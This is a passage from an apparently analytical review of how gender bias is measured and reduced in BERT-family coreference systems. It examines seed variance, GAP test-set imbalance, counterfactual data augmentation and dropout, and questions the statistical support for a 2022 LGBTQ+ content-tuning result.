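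They then trained each of the 25 copies for another 50,000 steps with CDA. The average r fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261. This drop is smaller than the difference between those two untreated copies, so comparing one treated model with a different untreated one could easily have hidden or exaggerated the effect. Comparing each treated copy with its own untreated version made the effect clear (p = 0.001). The small change in accuracy was not significant.

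Sellam and colleagues calculated these p-values with a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. For the CDA comparison, they drew 25 copies of BERT at random from the 25 available, allowing repeats, drew 60 occupations from the 60 in the same way, and recalculated the effect. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the p-value to be the share of repetitions in which the effect had the wrong sign. The method therefore accounts for variation from the choice of both models and test items.

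Another comparison shows why both the models and the occupations need to be resampled. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more copies of BERT with CDA from the start, and these had an average r of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for CDA as extra training. Starting early seemed to help, but the p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both. It was 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations and 0.005 when they resampled only the models, which would have made an inconclusive result look strong.

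The wide range of r does not apply directly to the 2022 experiment. Winogender's r is calculated from 60 occupations, while the GAP ratio is calculated from 2,000 passages and may vary less. The tuned encoders in 2022 also started from the same released models as their untuned counterparts, so differences between pretraining runs cannot explain why the ratios changed. The order of the text in content tuning and the seed for task training could still have caused the change. The result also may not hold for a BERT model from another pretraining run, which might respond differently to the same tweets.

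More recent work has found that random seeds matter in many kinds of fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 in accuracy over five seeds on one language-understanding task, a standard deviation of more than four points. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined human-like errors of judgement in language models tuned on the same data with three different seeds. Some seeds gave bias scores near zero and others gave much higher scores, although averaging over seeds revealed stable patterns. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the error bar that researchers usually report.

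Of these studies, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) is the most similar to work on the gender gap. It compared how well a speech model performed for different groups, using six training runs that differed only in random seed. For Black speakers, for whom the model performed worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the interval a researcher would have calculated from one run.

Some measures of bias are more stable. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) tracked how fine-tuning shifted bias in the internal representations of a Llama model. The standard deviation across three seeds was only 0.003 on each of two datasets. This measure is intrinsic, however, whereas the GAP ratio and the speech scores are extrinsic.

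Even modest variation between training runs would considerably weaken the 2022 result. Suppose repeated runs of one system had true GAP ratios with a standard deviation of 0.01. A comparison involves two runs, so the standard error of a change would rise from 0.012 to √(0.012² + 2 × 0.01²), or about 0.019. The largest falls would then be only about one standard error. The mean fall over all eight comparisons would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero, even if the comparisons were correlated only through the untuned systems they share. The 0.01 figure is an assumption that cannot be tested with Felkner and colleagues' single runs.

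### Whether the untuned systems were retrained

Felkner and colleagues describe the untuned systems as released language models that they fine-tuned on OntoNotes. Their GAP figures suggest something different. Kocijan and colleagues had already tested coreference systems built on the same four encoders, using checkpoints, or saved copies of trained models, from the developers. The two sets of GAP scores are identical to the last printed digit:

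| Encoder | GAP F1 and ratio: untuned, 2022 | GAP F1 and ratio: released checkpoints | OntoNotes F1: untuned, 2022 | OntoNotes F1: published by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.4, 0.97 | 82.4, 0.97 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| BERT-large | 85.6, 0.97 | 85.6, 0.97 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| SpanBERT-base | 85.5, 0.96 | 85.5, 0.96 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| SpanBERT-large | 87.7, 0.95 | 87.7, 0.95 | 80.1 | 79.6 |

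Newly trained systems would be very unlikely to match this well. If each new run were equally likely to score any of ten F1 values spaced 0.1 points apart, all four scores would match by chance once in 10,000 times, even without requiring the ratios to match. The most likely explanation is that the untuned GAP scores come from the developers' checkpoints.

It would have been easy to obtain them that way. Some of the configurations supplied with Joshi and colleagues' code load checkpoints already trained on OntoNotes, according to the setup instructions on *coref*, a page in the software directory kandi. A user can score these checkpoints without training anything.

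The OntoNotes figures do not show whether Felkner and colleagues retrained the systems or used the released checkpoints. Three of the four figures differ from the published scores, as they would after retraining. But Kocijan and colleagues mention that the BERT checkpoints they received were not the ones used for the published results, so a released checkpoint could also score 74.1 where the paper gives 73.9. Felkner and colleagues may also have retrained the systems for OntoNotes and used the released checkpoints only for GAP. Their training logs would show what they did.

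If the untuned systems were not retrained for the GAP comparison, each tuned system differs from its baseline in two ways. It had extra training on LGBTQ+ text, and it learned coreference in a different run, perhaps with other software versions or settings. The developers may also have released the best of several runs, in which case a new run would tend to score slightly lower even without content tuning. Such differences would affect all eight comparisons, so they could produce seven falls and no rises even if the news and tweets had no effect. The sign test's p-value of 0.016 would then not be evidence that content tuning lowered the scores.

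Joshi and colleagues reported GAP ratios of 0.96 for BERT-base and 0.95 for BERT-large, but the released checkpoints have ratios of 0.97 for both. The choice of baseline therefore matters, because two versions of the same BERT system, neither tuned on LGBTQ+ text, differ by about as much as the tuned and untuned systems did in 2022. For BERT-large, the difference is probably a little smaller than the 0.02 between the printed ratios, since the published F1 scores give a ratio of 0.955.

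Three of the four BERT comparisons become rises when measured against the published ratios, and only BERT-base tuned on tweets still shows a fall. With the four falls for SpanBERT, that makes five falls and three rises. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 73% of the time.

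## How the test set itself can produce or enlarge a gap

A system that handles "he" and "she" identically could still show a gender gap, either by chance or because the test passages with "she" are harder. For example, a program might ignore the pronoun and pick one of the names in the passage at random. If each passage about a man contains five names and each passage about a woman contains six, the program will be right 20% of the time for men and 17% for women. Its ratio of feminine to masculine accuracy is then 0.83, although it uses no information about gender.

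### Uneven difficulty in GAP

Kocijan and colleagues found this kind of imbalance when they marked every personal name in the GAP test set by hand. The feminine passages contain 6.30 names on average and the masculine ones 5.55. The correct name is also farther from the pronoun in the feminine passages, on average 2.32 names away, compared with 1.86 in the masculine ones.

The way Wikipedia covers women is probably part of the cause. Webster and colleagues noticed that many of its feminine pronouns refer to film and television characters, in passages that tend to name the performer as well. Women also appear more often under two names, such as a stage name and a married name.

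To measure the effect, Kocijan and colleagues replaced F1 with accuracy, the share of passages in which a program finds the right name. GAP's usual scoring checks only two names per passage, so it penalizes a program more for picking the wrong one of those two than for picking a third name, though both answers are equally wrong. The ratio of accuracy on feminine passages to accuracy on masculine passages should be 1 for a program without gender bias. It was 0.849 for random guessing among the marked names, 0.776 for always picking the nearest name, and 1.347 for always picking the third-nearest. The last rule looks heavily biased in favour of women only because the third-nearest name is right more often in the feminine passages.

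In their 2025 survey of fairness datasets, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the two halves of GAP as comparable in difficulty. They mention the extra names in feminine passages, but reason that Webster and colleagues compensated by discarding passages in which "she" referred to both names. Kocijan and colleagues counted the names after that step and found that the feminine passages in the finished test set still had more. Zhang and colleagues also treat the masculine and feminine passages as near-matches that differ mainly in the pronoun, but their own word counts suggest other differences, with "driver" and "mechanic" unusually common near masculine pronouns and "librarian" and "caretaker" near feminine ones.

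### Reweighting the passages

Swapping the genders in Wikipedia text would produce false statements about real people, so Kocijan and colleagues gave each passage a weight instead. Suppose that 60 feminine passages and 40 masculine ones contain exactly eight names. Weights of about 0.83 and 1.25 make each group count as 50 passages. The researchers looked for weights that achieve this balance for every number of names and every position of the right name at once. For n passages with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the conditions are:

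- wᵢ ≥ 0 for every passage
- Σ wᵢ over all passages = n
- Σ wᵢ over feminine passages = Σ wᵢ over masculine passages
- Σ wᵢ over feminine passages in S = Σ wᵢ over masculine passages in S, for every group S

Each group S contains either all passages with exactly k names or all passages where the right name is the k-th nearest to the pronoun. Many sets of weights meet these conditions, and very uneven weights would let a few unusual passages dominate the result. Kocijan and colleagues therefore chose the set that minimises the sum of max(wᵢ, wⱼ) over all pairs of passages of the same gender, which keeps the weights as close to equal as the conditions allow. The weighted accuracy for each gender is the total weight of the passages a system resolves correctly, divided by the total weight of all passages of that gender.

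| Program | Accuracy ratio | Accuracy ratio after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Random name | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| Nearest name | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| Third-nearest name | 1.347 | 1.006 |
| BERT-base | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| BERT-large | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SpanBERT-base | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SpanBERT-large | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Reweighting removes the false bias of the guessing rules but barely changes the ratios for the four neural systems. A few passages had very large weights, up to 9.72, so the researchers repeated the calculation without the most lopsided groups. The neural systems' ratios stayed within 0.01 of the first reweighted values.

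The number of names and the pronoun's distance from the correct name therefore do not explain why these systems do worse on the feminine passages. Other differences between the feminine and masculine passages still might, because the method balances only the properties researchers have thought to measure.

### The same passage with the genders swapped

A more thorough solution is to test both genders on the same text. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) does this with passages from 1,575 books of fiction, where swapping genders rarely contradicts known facts. Each passage contains two men's names and two women's names. In one, Tom tries to keep up a conversation with Julia, who prefers to talk to Herbert. The researchers made a second version by swapping the two men with each other and the two women with each other. They made two more by swapping men with women, so that Maria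 tries to talk to Herbert. They kept a group of four only if annotators gave the matching answer for every version, which left 4,008 passages in 1,002 groups.

SpanBERT-large had quite different gaps depending on the passages:

| Test passages | Accuracy, masculine | Accuracy, feminine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 85.10 | 79.80 | 5.30 |
| Fiction, original versions only | 75.25 | 78.44 | −3.19 |
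| Fiction, all four versions | 77.25 | 75.40 | 1.85 |

On the original fiction, the system did better on feminine pronouns. With about 500 passages for each gender, that reversal could be due to chance, but the result differs from the GAP result by 8.5 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. The 1.85-point difference in the last row cannot come from one gender's texts being harder, since every text appears equally often with each gender. It is statistically significant, so the system does have a gap of its own.

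The comparison between fiction and Wikipedia shows that the choice of passages can change the measured gap by several points, more than content tuning changed it in 2022. Something other than the number and position of names may account for much of the gap measured on GAP. However, fiction differs from Wikipedia in too many ways to treat the difference between 5.30 and 1.85 as an artefact of GAP.

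### Whether a general loss of accuracy explains the 2022 result

Felkner and colleagues tested the tuned and untuned systems on the same passages, so uneven difficulty alone cannot explain why the ratio changed. It could explain the change if content tuning made the systems slightly worse at coreference in general. Errors would increase first on the hardest passages, and more of those are feminine, so the score on "she" would fall further than the score on "he". Any further training that slightly weakened the model would then have the same effect, with or without LGBTQ+ content.

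Older systems give this idea some support. Subramanian and Roth (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training*, reported GAP scores for two generations of the same neural design. The weaker system had an F1 of 60.0 on feminine pronouns and 68.7 on masculine ones, a ratio of 0.87. The stronger one had 70.6 and 75.8, a ratio of 0.93. However, SpanBERT-large had the lowest ratio of the untuned systems in the 2022 experiment, even though it was the most accurate.

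The explanation fits BERT-base tuned on tweets, which lost 0.6 points of F1 on GAP while its ratio fell by 0.02. It does not fit SpanBERT-large tuned on news, whose ratio fell by the same amount with no loss of F1. That system did lose 0.7 points on OntoNotes, so it may have become slightly worse at coreference in general. But a general weakening should not have raised its estimated score on masculine pronouns in GAP, which went up by about a point.

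It is also possible to calculate how large a fall in the ratio this explanation allows. The most favourable assumption is that every bit of the loss fell on feminine pronouns. Since overall F1 is roughly the mean of the two scores, the feminine score would then drop by twice the overall loss:

Largest possible fall in ratio = 2 × loss in overall F1 ÷ F1 (masculine, untuned)

| System | Loss in overall F1 | Largest possible fall in ratio | Reported fall in ratio |
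|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, news | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| BERT-base, tweets | 0.6 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| BERT-large, news | 0.3 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| BERT-large, tweets | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| SpanBERT-base, news | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| SpanBERT-base, tweets | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| SpanBERT-large, news | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| SpanBERT-large, tweets | 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

Allowing for rounding, six of the eight results are within the limit. The exceptions are the two SpanBERT models tuned on news, which had two of the three largest falls.

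The limit is very generous, because some masculine passages are hard too. Before tuning, BERT-base fell about 18.9 points short of a perfect score on feminine pronouns and 16.4 points short on masculine ones. If tuning on tweets had increased both shortfalls by the same proportion, the feminine score would have fallen by 0.64 points and the masculine score by 0.56, lowering the ratio by only 0.001. Results from the two older systems suggest a somewhat stronger link, about 0.0066 in the ratio for each point of overall F1, but even at that rate a loss of 0.6 points would lower the ratio by just 0.004.

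So even in the case that fits best, the change is in the right direction but probably the wrong size. General weakening may explain a small part of several of the falls, with the rest due to chance or some other cause.

### Differences that cancel out

GAP's ratio is an average over many passages, so it can hide gendered behaviour. Xie and colleagues describe two groups of four passages. In one group, a system is right on both masculine versions and wrong on both feminine ones, and in the other it does the reverse. Within each group, gender determines whether the system is right, yet its overall accuracy is 50% for each gender and the gap is zero.

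Their alternative measure counts how often a system is right on one version of a passage and wrong on another:

ΔI = I(across) − I(within)

I(across) is the share of such disagreements among pairs of versions with different genders. I(within) is the same share among pairs with the same gender, where only the names are swapped. Subtracting I(within) from I(across) gives ΔI, which removes the large effect of the names themselves. For SpanBERT-large, I(across) is 7.53% and I(within) is 6.04%, so ΔI is 1.50%.

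Differences in opposite directions do not cancel in ΔI. Suppose that, for one group of passages, a system has a probability p of being right on each masculine version and q on each feminine version, independently. The expected disagreement is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) across genders and p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) within them. Subtracting the second from the first gives (p − q)², which is positive whichever gender the system favours. BERT-large's accuracy gap is 0.50 points, which is not significant, but its ΔI is 2.30%. On these assumptions, its probability of being right on a given text typically differs between genders by √0.023, or about 15 percentage points.

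The two measures can also disagree about whether debiasing worked. Xie and colleagues trained the systems on OntoNotes with CDA, using placeholders for names:

| System | Accuracy gap before CDA | Accuracy gap after | ΔI before CDA | ΔI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.59 | 1.90 | 4.79 | 2.30 |
| BERT-large | 0.50 | 2.99 | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| SpanBERT-base | 2.30 | 5.14 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| SpanBERT-large | 1.85 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 1.45 |

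CDA made BERT-large much more biased as measured by the accuracy gap, but slightly less biased as measured by ΔI. This could happen if the training mostly removed differences that favoured women, which had been offsetting those that favoured men. Swapping men's and women's names instead of using placeholders worked better, lowering ΔI for all four systems and leaving no accuracy gap above one point.

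The 2022 result is ambiguous in the same way. A system whose GAP ratio falls from 0.97 to 0.95 might depend more on gender than before, or it might depend less on gender and have lost some differences that favoured women. GAP has no gender-swapped versions of its passages, so its scores cannot show which of these happened.

### Grammatical case

A score for "feminine pronouns" also combines "she" with "her", and systems do not handle the two equally well. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found that 89 of Winogender's 120 templates use a subject pronoun ("he", "she"), 27 use a possessive ("his", "her") and only 4 use an object pronoun ("him", "her"). They wrote a new set with 120 templates of each kind and corrected other faults, such as paired sentences that differed before the pronoun. The nine models they tested scored an average of about 10 F1 points lower on the new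 set.

Object pronouns were the hardest for every model. FLAN-T5-xl, one of the best, was right on 94.3% of subject pronouns, 89.3% of possessives and 81.9% of object pronouns. "Him" is about half as common as "he" or "his" in large collections of training text, which the researchers suspect is part of the reason.

The models' links between pronouns and occupations also changed with the pronoun's grammatical case. Gautam and colleagues listed the occupations for which SpanBERT-large wrongly favoured or avoided a feminine pronoun. The list for "she" had no occupations in common with the list for "her" as an object, and overlapped by 29% with the list for possessive "her".

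Winogender's shortage of object pronouns can hide a gap between "he" and "she", though it does not create one, because both pronouns use the same templates. If training lowered a system's accuracy on "her" as an object by 30 points and changed nothing else, the feminine score on Winogender would fall by only one point, because 4 in every 120 feminine sentences use "her" as an object.

The mix of grammatical cases in GAP differs by gender. Zhang and colleagues found that "she" makes up about 41% of the feminine pronouns and "he" about 36% of the masculine ones. Subject pronouns are usually easier to resolve, so this difference should slightly favour the feminine half. The rest of the mix is harder to compare because "her" can be either an object or a possessive.

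### Confidence in different pronouns

Recent studies of large language models often measure confidence as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. The usual measure sorts answers into bins B by confidence and averages the mismatch:

Calibration error = Σ (|B| ÷ n) × |accuracy in B − average confidence in B|

where |B| is the number of answers in a bin and n is the total.

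*The Confidence Trap* calculated this error for six open models by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in each sentence. Its "accuracy" is agreement with human annotators about which pronoun fits the stereotype. A high score therefore means that a model shares the annotators' stereotypes. It does not measure whether the model can identify the person a pronoun refers to.

Gemma-2-9B's calibration error on WinoBias depends heavily on how the sentences are grouped. The error was 0.067 on sentences that annotators labelled male and 0.895 on those labelled female. Grouping the same sentences by the pronoun the model chose reverses the order, with an error of 0.438 for the male pronoun and 0.156 for the female one. A model that confidently answers "he" almost everywhere would produce this pattern. It would be right on nearly all the sentences labelled male and wrong on nearly all those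 labelled female, so its "he" answers would be right only about half the time.

An overall score can also improve while results for one group get worse. Gemma-2-27B had a lower total error than the 9B model (0.366 compared with 0.429), but its error when it predicted the female pronoun was more than double the 9B model's (0.381 compared with 0.156).

The words that identify a group can themselves affect a model's confidence. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models*, added descriptions such as body type or social class to people in coreference sentences and found differences in confidence of up to 40%. Confidence also fell when the added words described a privileged group. Some of the drop for a disadvantaged group may therefore come from adding any description, in which case comparing only with the plain sentence would overstate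 the bias.

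## What the training text does and does not teach

Felkner and colleagues expected LGBTQ+ news and tweets to make coreference systems treat "she" and "he" more equally, but such text may contain very little that could have this effect. A tweet about a woman and her wife gives a language model practice with the words people use for lesbian couples, but almost none in deciding which of two women "she" refers to, which is what GAP tests. If this explanation is right, content tuning failed to narrow the gender gap because the text gave the model almost no practice in that skill.

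### What a hidden word rewards

If content tuning hides "wife" in the invented tweet "So proud of my sister and her wife at the march today," the model learns to predict "wife" where it may have predicted "husband" before. The WinoQueer-v0 sentence pairs measure something very similar, so BERT's improved scores on them are unsurprising. If "her" is hidden instead, the model only has to match the pronoun to "sister", because "her" could not plausibly refer to anyone else in the sentence.

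Sentences about two people can teach more. Suppose a model gives probability π to a hidden pronoun referring to person A and 1 − π to its referring to person B. Let g_A be the probability of "she" if the pronoun refers to A, and g_B the probability of "she" if it refers to B. Then

P("she") = π g_A + (1 − π) g_B

Language models do not calculate these quantities separately, but the formula shows what training can reward. In "Maria phoned Joan because she needed a lift", g_A and g_B are both close to 1, so P("she") is close to 1 whatever π is. The model can predict the hidden pronoun without working out who needed the lift. The same is true of GAP passages, because the two names always share a gender.

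If Maria phones John instead, g_B is close to 0 and P("she") is roughly π, so the model can predict the pronoun well only by working out who needed the lift. Repeated names have a similar effect. If the writer uses "Maria" where "she" would do and the training procedure hides the name, the model has to choose between Maria and Joan. Plain text can therefore teach some coreference. But any newspaper has both kinds of sentence, and text about same-sex couples may have fewer that pair a woman with a man.

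Training on sentences that contradict a stereotype can even push a model towards the stereotyped answer. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", "she" is the physician. Let π be the model's probability that the pronoun refers to the physician, and g its probability that a person in a given occupation is a woman. Suppose g matches the US labour statistics behind WinoBias, in which 38% of physicians and 95% of secretaries are women. If π is 0.5, P("she") is 0.665. Training on this sentence raises P("she"). It can do so by raising g for physicians, which weakens the stereotype, or by lowering π, which makes the model more likely to choose the secretary.

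A gender-swapped copy removes this problem. The same sentence now appears once with "she" and once with "he", and the average training error is

−½ log P("she") − ½ log[1 − P("she")]

This is smallest when P("she") is ½, which holds for every π only if g is ½ for every occupation. Training on swapped plain text therefore pushes a model to drop occupational stereotypes, but the swapped text adds no information about whom a pronoun refers to. Coreference annotations provide that information. If A is the right answer, the error is −log π, so training raises π directly, and adding a swapped copy trains the model to make the same link for "he" as for "she".

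Swapped plain text should therefore reduce the stereotype gap without necessarily making a system better at resolving "she", while annotated examples could do both. There is no obvious reason for LGBTQ+ text to do either. Its effect also depends on how often it uses each pronoun, which Felkner and colleagues did not report. Ordinary text uses male terms more often than female ones. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) found that male terms made up 1.83% and female terms 1.30% of a close reconstruction of BERT's original training text.

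### Annotated examples

OntoNotes is more lopsided still. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the people and characters it refers to with gendered pronouns are male, and that male mentions are more than twice as likely to include a job title. Their full treatment combined a gender-swapped copy of OntoNotes with debiased word vectors, but they also tried each ingredient separately, replacing names with neutral codes in every case. The table gives the results on the harder WinoBias development sentences:

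| Training of the neural system | F1, matches stereotype | F1, contradicts it | Average F1 | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and vectors | 76.0 | 49.4 | 62.7 | 26.6 |
| Debiased vectors | 67.2 | 59.3 | 63.2 | 7.9 |
| Swapped copy | 65.1 | 59.2 | 62.2 | 5.9 |
| Both | 63.9 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 1.1 |

Either ingredient removed most of the gap, but neither made the system much better at finding the right person. On the separate test sentences, the full treatment cut the gap from 27.2 points to 2.1 but left average F1 unchanged at 61.3. The system lost 12.5 points on sentences that match a stereotype and gained 12.6 on those that contradict one, because it had stopped relying on stereotypes, which had helped on half the sentences and hurt on the other half. On the easier test sentences, the gap fell from 11.3 points to 0.4, but average F1 dropped from 82.9 to 78.2.

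The same system may have had little bias to remove in ordinary text. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in the OntoNotes development set, turning a mostly male collection into a mostly female one, the neural system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. They concluded that systems often ignore gender when other clues are strong enough. However, OntoNotes has so many easy links that overall F1 could fall only slightly even if performance on difficult pronouns fell more.

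A later experiment measured the gender gap directly. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for 14 grammatical patterns that usually link an occupation to a pronoun. The resulting dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences. They fine-tuned a SpanBERT coreference system on about 29,900 sentences that contradict stereotypes, such as ones about female police officers, and tested it on 1,720 sentences that human annotators had checked.

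The difference between masculine and feminine pronouns fell from 10.2 points to 5.8, and the stereotype gap fell from 6.0 to 2.9. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 64.1%. As the missing-signal explanation predicts, examples that reward linking "she" to the right person narrowed the gender gap.

The evidence is weaker than those figures make it look. Only 383 of the 1,720 test sentences have a feminine pronoun. If the overall accuracy covers all of them, the system went from about 57.2% to 59.6% on feminine pronouns and from 67.4% to 65.4% on masculine ones. It therefore got roughly nine more feminine sentences right and 26 more masculine ones wrong. Levy and colleagues report one result for each version, without error bars. By the coin-toss method used earlier for GAP, the change in the gender gap would be statistically significant only if one version was right and the other wrong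 on fewer than about 15% of the sentences.

Some test sentences may also have been in the training data. Levy and colleagues describe the test set as held out, but they drew it from BUG, which contains 29,877 sentences that contradict stereotypes, almost exactly the number they trained on. If they did not remove the 420 test sentences of this type before training, the results exaggerate the improvement.

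The automatic labels also introduced errors. Annotators judged about 85% of a sample to be correct. In one example, which begins "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right", the search pattern wrongly links "her" to the physician. Training on such sentences rewards the wrong answer and may account for some of the lost accuracy.

### Plain text with the genders swapped

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) on plain text lowered the correlation r from 0.37 to 0.25 in BERT-large. Webster and colleagues saw a larger drop in ALBERT-large, from 0.50 to 0.12. Accuracy on OntoNotes fell by only one point in each model. Training on gender-swapped text can therefore weaken occupational stereotypes in a coreference system without any new annotations.

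Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) did not help when Webster and colleagues had the models predict people's occupations from online biographies. For each occupation, they compared how often the models correctly classified the women and the men who held it, then measured how steeply this difference rose with the share of women in the occupation. For BERT-large, the slope was 0.29 before CDA and 0.32 after, a change no larger than the variation between training runs. For ALBERT, it was 0.36 before and 0.38 after.

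Webster and colleagues noticed that the tests on which CDA helped most all use the list of gendered words that guided the swapping. They also pointed out that a model with no concept of gender would have a correlation of zero on the coreference test, but that equal accuracy on biographies is harder to achieve. People may describe women and men differently, and a model may need to know this to recognise both equally well. The GAP ratio poses the same difficulty because it compares accuracy on passages about women with accuracy on different passages about men.

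CDA can still affect more than the words it swaps. In one experiment, Webster and colleagues swapped only first names beginning with A to M, choosing the gender of each replacement at random. They counted how many of the model's suggestions for filling a blank depended significantly on the gender of a name. The average per sentence template fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for names beginning with A to M and from 2.5 to 2.0 for the other names, which they had not swapped.

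None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of swapping from that of training on more text. Trhlik and colleagues separated the two effects with a small BERT-like model trained from scratch on about 100 million words. They added a swapped copy of every sentence containing a gendered term, which enlarged the corpus by 59%. For comparison, they trained another model on a corpus enlarged by the same number of randomly duplicated sentences. Both models lost a little language ability, but the swapped copies clearly reduced measured bias, while the duplicates reduced it only slightly. Four training runs with different seeds gave similar results for the swapped corpus.

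This is good evidence that the content of the added sentences matters. But the bias measures were intrinsic and tested whether the model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences. Trhlik and colleagues considered models of this size too weak for advanced tests of bias in finished systems.

### Forgetting during further training

Extra training can also damage abilities a model already has. In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) collected Wikipedia sentences about occupations, added gender-swapped copies and trained the language model RoBERTa on the result. To test coreference, they trained the model briefly on GAP and had it choose between two candidate referents for the pronoun in Winogender sentences. They tested general ability with GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

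| Training steps on swapped text | Winogender accuracy | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.9 | 86.5 |
| 20,000 | 51.6 | 82.7 |
| 50,000 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| 100,000 | 57.3 | 80.2 |

After 20,000 steps, more than half of the model's eventual loss on GLUE had occurred, but only about a tenth of its eventual gain on Winogender. The largest losses were in judging whether a sentence is grammatical (64.1 to 38.9) and whether one sentence follows from another (78.4 to 60.2), two tasks with little training data of their own.

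Most of the forgetting came from the narrow choice of text rather than from gender swapping. When Fatemi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the same Wikipedia sentences without swapping any genders, the GLUE average still fell to 81.4. The choice of text therefore lowered the average by about 5 points, and swapping lowered it by about 1 more. LGBTQ+ news and tweets are also narrow collections, so the 2022 tuning could have caused forgetting too, though probably much less, given how little the systems lost on OntoNotes.

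The Winogender gain is harder to interpret. Guessing between two candidates gives 50% accuracy, so the untreated model was barely solving the task. Fatemi and colleagues report no Winogender score for a model trained on the unswapped text, which might have produced the same improvement by giving the model more sentences about occupations. They also treat higher accuracy as a sign of less bias and do not compare accuracy on "he" and "she".

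Fatemi and colleagues' own method avoided much of the damage. It leaves RoBERTa unchanged and trains only new vectors for 303 occupation names, starting from random values. Winogender accuracy rose to 64.5%, and the GLUE average fell only to 83.3. They attribute part of the benefit to the random starting values, which discard the old gender associations before training begins. If they are right, the new text did not produce all of the improvement.

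### Less bias from ordinary text

An experiment that used no special text is a greater problem for the missing-signal explanation. Webster and colleagues trained BERT-large for another 100,000 steps on a random sample of English Wikipedia, with more dropout than usual. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one connection. The team raised the dropout rate from 10% to 15% in the part of the network that relates words to one another, and to 20% elsewhere.

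The correlation with the labour statistics fell from 0.37 to 0.10, further than with CDA. For ALBERT, whose released version uses no dropout, a dropout rate of 5% lowered the correlation from 0.50 to 0.21. The training text contained no swapped sentences, and the researchers did not choose it to contradict stereotypes. A coreference system can evidently become less stereotyped without training on text that favours less stereotyped predictions.

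The size of the effect is uncertain. Webster and colleagues tried several dropout rates and reported the combination with the lowest correlations, which tends to overstate the method's benefit. Their search included BERT's usual dropout rate, but they do not report that result, so the effect of the extra Wikipedia training alone is unknown. BERT's F1 on OntoNotes also fell from 0.93 to 0.88, and a system that makes more errors of every kind may follow the labour statistics less closely just because its answers are more erratic. This is less of a concern for ALBERT, whose F1 fell by only one point.

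Dropout is consistent with the part of the explanation about whom "she" refers to. It may work by weakening associations between words, and a system can lose its associations between jobs and genders without learning anything about reference. The biography results fit this account, since dropout left the slope at 0.29 in BERT and 0.36 in ALBERT.

Trhlik and colleagues deleted the toxic and hateful sentences from their corpus, about 3.4% of the total, and the model's bias scores fell significantly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced the model's language ability by as much but did not reduce bias as far. The 2022 tweets came partly from searches for anti-transgender bill numbers, so they may include hostile messages that worked against the intended effect.

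### When one bias falls and another rises

Swapped text can remove stereotypes while a general preference for "he" remains or even grows. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues hid the gendered pronouns in OntoNotes sentences and trained one copy of BERT to predict them. They trained another copy on the same sentences plus gender-swapped versions. They then used WinoBias sentences to measure stereotyping and skew:

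| Model | Stereotyping | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 17.3 | 43.8 |
| Trained on original sentences | 7.9 | 57.2 |
| Trained on original and swapped sentences | 0.1 | 49.8 |

The published table appears to print the two measures under each other's headings for both trained models, and the paper's discussion uses the same labels. The values here come from applying the paper's formulas to its F1 scores. By these values, swapped training almost eliminated stereotyping but left BERT more skewed than it was at the start.

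After training on balanced text, the model no longer distinguished between occupations, but it answered "he" about 91% of the time. In theory, the balanced text should have made "he" and "she" equally likely. The model's F1 on feminine pronouns was 14.8, both in sentences that match stereotypes and in those that contradict them. If half the sentences call for "she" and the model answers "she" with probability q regardless of occupation, its F1 is q ÷ (0.5 + q), so q must be about 0.09.

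This may overstate the problem, because De Vassimon Manela and colleagues analysed only sentences in which the probabilities of "he" and "she" differed by at least 0.1, which excluded any sentence that training had nearly balanced. The test also measures pronoun prediction, not coreference. Even so, it is a clear case of training against bias that reduced a stereotype gap but increased another gender difference.

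Their other correction had a similar effect. It divides the probability of each pronoun by its probability in the same sentence with the occupations hidden. In the base version of RoBERTa, it cut stereotyping from 32.8 to 12.9 but raised skew from 9.2 to 46.6. The paper's abstract reports the reverse, with skew falling and stereotyping rising, but its discussion of the results agrees with these figures.

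Training on swapped text can also leave BERT with stereotypes unrelated to occupation. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues replaced the occupations with "person" and labelled each sentence by how competent that person seemed. Before this training, BERT chose feminine pronouns for 16% of both the competent and the incompetent people. Afterward, the share was 28% for incompetent people and 14% for competent ones. Four of the researchers assigned the labels and agreed only moderately, so this result needs confirmation.

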